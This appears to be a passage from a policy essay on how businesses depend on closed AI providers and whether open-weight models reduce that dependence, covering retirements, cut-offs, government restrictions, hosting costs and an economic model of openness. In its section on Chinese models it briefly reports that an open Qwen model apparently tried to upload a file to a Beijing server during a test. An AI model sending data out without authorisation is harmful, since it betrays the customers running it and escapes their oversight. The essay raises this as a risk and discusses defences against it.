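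Market concentration limits a customer's choice of providers, but it does not measure how hard it is to switch. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A firm might lose share this quickly even if its customers could not leave, because the market is growing so fast that most of the spending is new. But such a firm still has to compete hard for new spending, and if it charges everyone the same price, its existing customers benefit too. Locked-in customers would have less of this protection if growth slowed.

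### Retired models and sudden cut-offs

A company that stays with a closed provider has to keep retesting its product because of the frequent changes that firms complained about to CDT. Moving to another closed provider would probably bring the same problem.

Planned retirements are the mildest version of the problem, because many customers have already moved on by the time a model disappears. Menlo found that within a month of Claude 4's release, the share of Anthropic's customers using the older Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. Retirement hurts companies like Verint, which had to replace the model behind a working service. Verint could choose a rival's model, so this was ordinary dependence. Dependence becomes lock-in when a customer has fine-tuned a closed model and cannot take the result elsewhere.

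A provider can also cut off a particular customer. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, which makes software for programmers. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. At the time, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf responded by promoting Google's Gemini at a discount and letting users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

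NTIA had described this risk for start-ups a year earlier. But Windsurf's product already worked with several models, so switching costs did not lock it in. It was vulnerable because many programmers wanted Claude in particular and could move to a competitor that still had it. Any product that depends on one supplier's superior model is vulnerable in this way, even if it can easily use another.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

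On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide, including for American customers, although export controls normally govern what foreigners may receive. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

For those 19 days, customers could use an older Claude model or switch to another company. The effect on each customer depended on how well it had prepared. A business with tested prompts for a second model might have lost some quality, while one that had built a product around something only Fable 5 could do might have had to suspend that product. Switching costs made the interruption more expensive but did not cause it, since even a customer that could have switched for free would have lost access to the two models.

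The risk was not confined to Anthropic. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called early government access to new models voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result amounts to licensing. A customer that left Anthropic for OpenAI would still have depended on a closed model that the government could restrict. This is strong evidence that customers depend on a government as well as a vendor, but only weak evidence of lock-in.

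### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic

The third harm, loss of control over what a model may do, can occur without any interruption. The closed models that refused to help Hugging Face's investigators were working as their developers intended. The investigators were not locked in, but they could not get what they needed from the leading closed providers.

The US Defense Department had a similar but much larger dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security danger.

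Anthropic challenged the designation, and the courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

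The government's argument is close to the one supporters of open weights make. If a supplier's power to change or restrict a model endangers the army, it may also endanger a bank or a hospital, and every closed provider has that power to some degree. The comparison has limits, because the government was defending a designation that Anthropic called punishment, and one court agreed with Anthropic about the parallel measure.

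The Pentagon could also switch providers more easily than most customers. Costa lists contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon had awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon objected to a condition of use, which a buyer can face on the first day of a contract, before it has built anything that would be costly to move. The case therefore shows how much control a closed provider keeps, but not that the customer was locked in. It also shows why some people would want the provider to keep that control, since the restrictions Anthropic sought would have protected Americans who had no part in the contract.

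## Do open weights remove the dependence?

Open weights free a customer from the company that trained the model, but only for the version the customer has downloaded. The customer still needs computers to run that model and, eventually, a better model to replace it. These dependences are weaker than dependence on a closed provider, because several companies usually compete to supply the computing and the old model keeps working until it is replaced. Most customers can't afford to remove them entirely.

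### What a downloaded copy secures

A downloaded model doesn't change unless its owner changes it, so Verint can keep using the open-weight Qwen3-32B for as long as it meets the company's needs. Other customers seem to value this too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines requests sent in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that connects customers to hosting companies. Customers were still using Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models had come out, perhaps because it had already passed their tests.

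The customer can also keep its data on its own machines, move to another host, and alter the model more deeply than an API allows. The customer can retrain any part and keep the result, compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, or train away refusals like those that stopped Hugging Face's investigators. The licence may forbid some of these changes or require payment for them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers free use to "many developers" rather than to all.

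### Computing power

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that open models do little to change who holds power in the AI industry. A few companies still control the chips, the cloud computers and the main software tools for building models. Nvidia's software, for instance, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Meta and Google created the two leading toolkits. NTIA had similar doubts about competition among the most advanced developers.

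This is a good objection to the claim that open weights make the industry more equal, but a weaker one to the claim that they help a particular customer. A supplier of computing power is easier to replace than a closed model, since the customer can run the same weights on different companies' machines. Meta lists versions of its software for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips. A customer that owns its chips can also keep using them if the chip maker refuses to sell it more.

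But owning the machines is expensive. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a company would take to recover the price of its hardware by no longer paying for a closed model.

| Open model | Hardware cost | Months to break even against GPT-5 | Against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | $2,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
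| gpt-oss-120B | $30,000 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | $60,000 | 34.0 | 4.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | $240,000 | 69.3 | 8.7 |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because Claude 4 Opus cost 12 times as much as GPT-5 for input and 7.5 times as much for output. The estimates assume the machines run at full capacity, but only during business hours. If a company could keep them busy around the clock, Kimi-K2 would break even against GPT-5 in about 17 months instead of 69. On the other hand, Pan and colleagues count only graphics chips and electricity, leaving out staff and maintenance, which could easily cost more than the electricity.

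In an invented example that includes those costs, the break-even time depends heavily on the API price. A company spends $240,000 on hardware and $10,000 a month on running it, to replace an API bill of $30,000 a month. It saves $20,000 a month and breaks even after 12 months. If the API provider then halves its price, the company saves only $5,000 a month compared with the new API bill, and at that rate the hardware would take 48 months to pay for itself.

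For a company that has already chosen an open model, the relevant comparison is with a hosting company's price, and self-hosting looks much worse by that measure. The Kimi-K2 machines in the table produce about 507 million tokens a month. Even if a host charged $2 per million tokens, far above the average of $0.23 that Nagle and Yue found for open models, the bill would be only about $1,000 a month. The company would need more than 20 years to recover its $240,000. Hosts can charge so little because they share their machines among many customers and keep them busy. For most companies, the reasons to self-host a large model are therefore privacy and control.

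The largest open models now need far more hardware than Kimi-K2 did. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, three times as many as Kimi-K2. At the precision Pan and colleagues assumed, the weights alone would fill 38 of the $15,000 chips in their study, at a cost of $570,000, though compression could reduce this. Smaller models need less hardware. Meta runs the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on two Apple desktop computers, but that setup is better suited to one person than to a call centre.

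### Differences between hosts

Most customers of open models will therefore rent them from a host, and they have many to choose from. Li and colleagues counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 on AI Ping. For popular models, most hosts charged about the same as the model's developer, but some were much faster than others. Some limited how much text the model could take in at once, which could make them useless for analysing long documents. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others, and some hosts reported success when a request had failed.

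The customer's existing software also narrows its choice of hosts. In tests of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 offered a given model through an interface that follows OpenAI's conventions, but only 3.6 offered it through one that follows Anthropic's. A company that wrote its software for Claude may have few hosts it can move to without changing its code.

Li and colleagues did not test whether a model's answers were equally good on different hosts. A host may compress the weights to save money or add its own safety filters, so a careful customer has to retest its product after switching. This makes changing hosts more expensive, but it is still much cheaper than changing models. Having a choice of hosts can also save money. For about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests, sending each one to a suitable host cost 37.8% less than the developer's official price. Several of the researchers work for AI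 Ping, which offers this kind of routing.

### Who will release the next model?

When a company abandons an open-source program, volunteers can often take it over, but they can do this only in part with an AI model. Developers can modify a published model, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. But training a new model that can compete with the best closed ones takes a great deal of computing power, so customers depend on a few well-funded developers to keep publishing new models.

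Developers of open-weight models can change what they release. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and an API. On 12 October it introduced its "most capable models" on its API, as Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes. It published weights for Muse Spark Open three days later, so the weights it released were no longer those of its best models.

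Alibaba has moved back and forth too. On 3 August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It did so, but withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, when it launched that model on 16 November. The August release was the exception, because Qwen3.8-Max was the first of the Max series with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, instead presents the November decision as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

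Developers have a reason to hold back their best models, since any host can sell a published model without having paid to train it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the future of open models will depend more on economics than on ability. As a compromise, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week and a half before releasing the weights.

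Governments can also reduce the supply. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around chip import limits. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot's major releases would come a year or more apart, twice the present interval, if it lost access to those data centres entirely.

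For now, customers who wait for open models don't have to wait long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so it has neither closed nor steadily widened.

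Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. In figures from spring 2026, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on a customer's own work. Even a ten-month lag would matter little to a company that uses a model to sort invoices, but it could matter a lot to one whose rivals use the latest coding model.

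### Dependence on Chinese models

The best open models are Chinese, so a European or American company that leaves a closed US provider may seem to be replacing one foreign or political risk with another. The usual reply is that nobody in China can withdraw a copy the company has already downloaded, which is correct as far as continuity of access is concerned.

The reply doesn't deal with what the model might do while it is running. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere competes with Qwen's developer, Alibaba, but customers still have reason to take the risk seriously. They can block such an upload by running the model without internet access, which they could not do with an API. Slanted answers and subtly insecure code are harder to detect. With the weights, outside researchers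 can at least look for such behaviour, and a customer can retrain the model if they find it.

A customer that doesn't want to take the risk can use an American open model, though it will be somewhat less capable. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model, 177 days behind the best closed model, about three months further behind than Kimi. Customers who rely on open models would also be left with that 177-day gap if Chinese developers stopped publishing.

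### Could compulsory openness make customers worse off?

A government might require openness to prevent developers from stopping publication whenever it suits them. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such a rule could backfire. They start from a dependence that open weights do not remove. What a company's staff have learned about one family of models may be useless with another, even if the weights of both are public.

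In the model, one developer sells to one customer, which adapts the AI for its own users. A rival developer arrives in the second period. The first developer chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness here covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. It makes the developer's own AI cheaper to adapt, but it also makes the rival's cheaper, because the customer can reuse what it has learned from public material. If Q is the amount of adaptation and c sets its cost, then the customer pays:

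- cQ²/(1 + η) in the first period;
- cQ²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η̄)] in the second period if it stays;
- cQ²/[(1 + η)(1 + η̄)] in the second period if it switches.

Here Q₁ is the adaptation done in the first period, k is how much that experience helps with the same model family, and η̄ is full openness. In the second period, both developers choose full openness and charge the low fee. The customer therefore stays if kQ₁ ≥ η̄, meaning its private experience is worth at least as much as the public knowledge that would help it leave.

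The developer's best plan depends on k. When k is small, keeping the customer is not worthwhile, so the developer charges the high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer go ("Harvest"). When k is larger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder ("Defend"). When k is larger still, it charges the low fee so that the customer uses the AI heavily and builds up enough experience to stay, which allows the developer to be more open ("Dominate").

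If the government requires full openness, a Dominate developer can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to offer the low fee and switches to Harvest. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its illustrative cases, with k set at 0.26. Welfare is the sum of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users.

| | Developer free to choose (Dominate) | Full openness required (Harvest) |
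|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period adaptation | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Second-period adaptation | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| First-period welfare | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Second-period welfare | 129.1 | 137.5 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

When k is above about 0.257, the rule worsens the first period more than it improves the second, so it lowers welfare overall. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap covers a narrow range in this example, because the model only allows k between 0 and about 0.267. The rule raises welfare when k is between 0.192 and 0.257, and it changes nothing below that because the developer is already fully open without it.

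The result also depends on strong assumptions: the two AIs are equally capable, there are only two possible fees, and the customer doesn't think ahead about becoming dependent. The trap can disappear if the customer can take enough of its experience to the rival, and Verint's old prompt did carry over well to new models. Most important for open weights, the result assumes that the first developer is the only seller of its own AI. Once a developer has published weights under a permissive licence, other hosts can sell the same model, so the developer would struggle to charge five times as much.

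The economic model is best read as a warning to governments that a developer told to be more open can change its prices in response. None of this supports banning open weights. The harm in the model comes from forcing a developer to be more open than it wants to be, whereas a ban would force developers to be less open and make their AI models more expensive to adapt. The economic model also leaves out safety, the main reason anyone proposes a ban.

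### Other ways to reduce dependence

A company can contract with several closed providers, which gives it bargaining power and a backup if it keeps prompts and tests ready for each. It still can't use their models for purposes that all the providers forbid, and it remains exposed to government restrictions like those of June 2026.

Contract terms can make it easier to leave a supplier. A customer could ask for long notice before a model is retired, a right to export its prompts and past conversations, and, if it has the bargaining power, a copy of its fine-tuned weights. Software buyers sometimes require the supplier to deposit its code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business, and AI customers could ask for the same arrangement for model weights. Law can help customers too small to negotiate. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers take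 their data to a competitor, but it exempts material that contains the provider's trade secrets. A fine-tuned version of a closed model may well fall under that exemption.

Some developers will install a closed model on the customer's premises. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini that can run in a customer's data centre without an internet connection. For a bank worried mainly about confidential data, this may work as well as open weights and may give the bank a stronger model. It also protects against outages at the developer. But the developer still sets the price at renewal and decides what the customer may change.

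Unlike these measures, public funding addresses the supply of future models, but its effect depends on how governments spend it. Xu and colleagues find that subsidizing customers' use of AI can lead a developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. Switzerland instead funded a model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 with its weights, its training code and detailed documentation of its training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is no substitute for the best closed models. A future Swiss government could stop funding new versions, but another institution with enough computing power could start from the published code and documentation.
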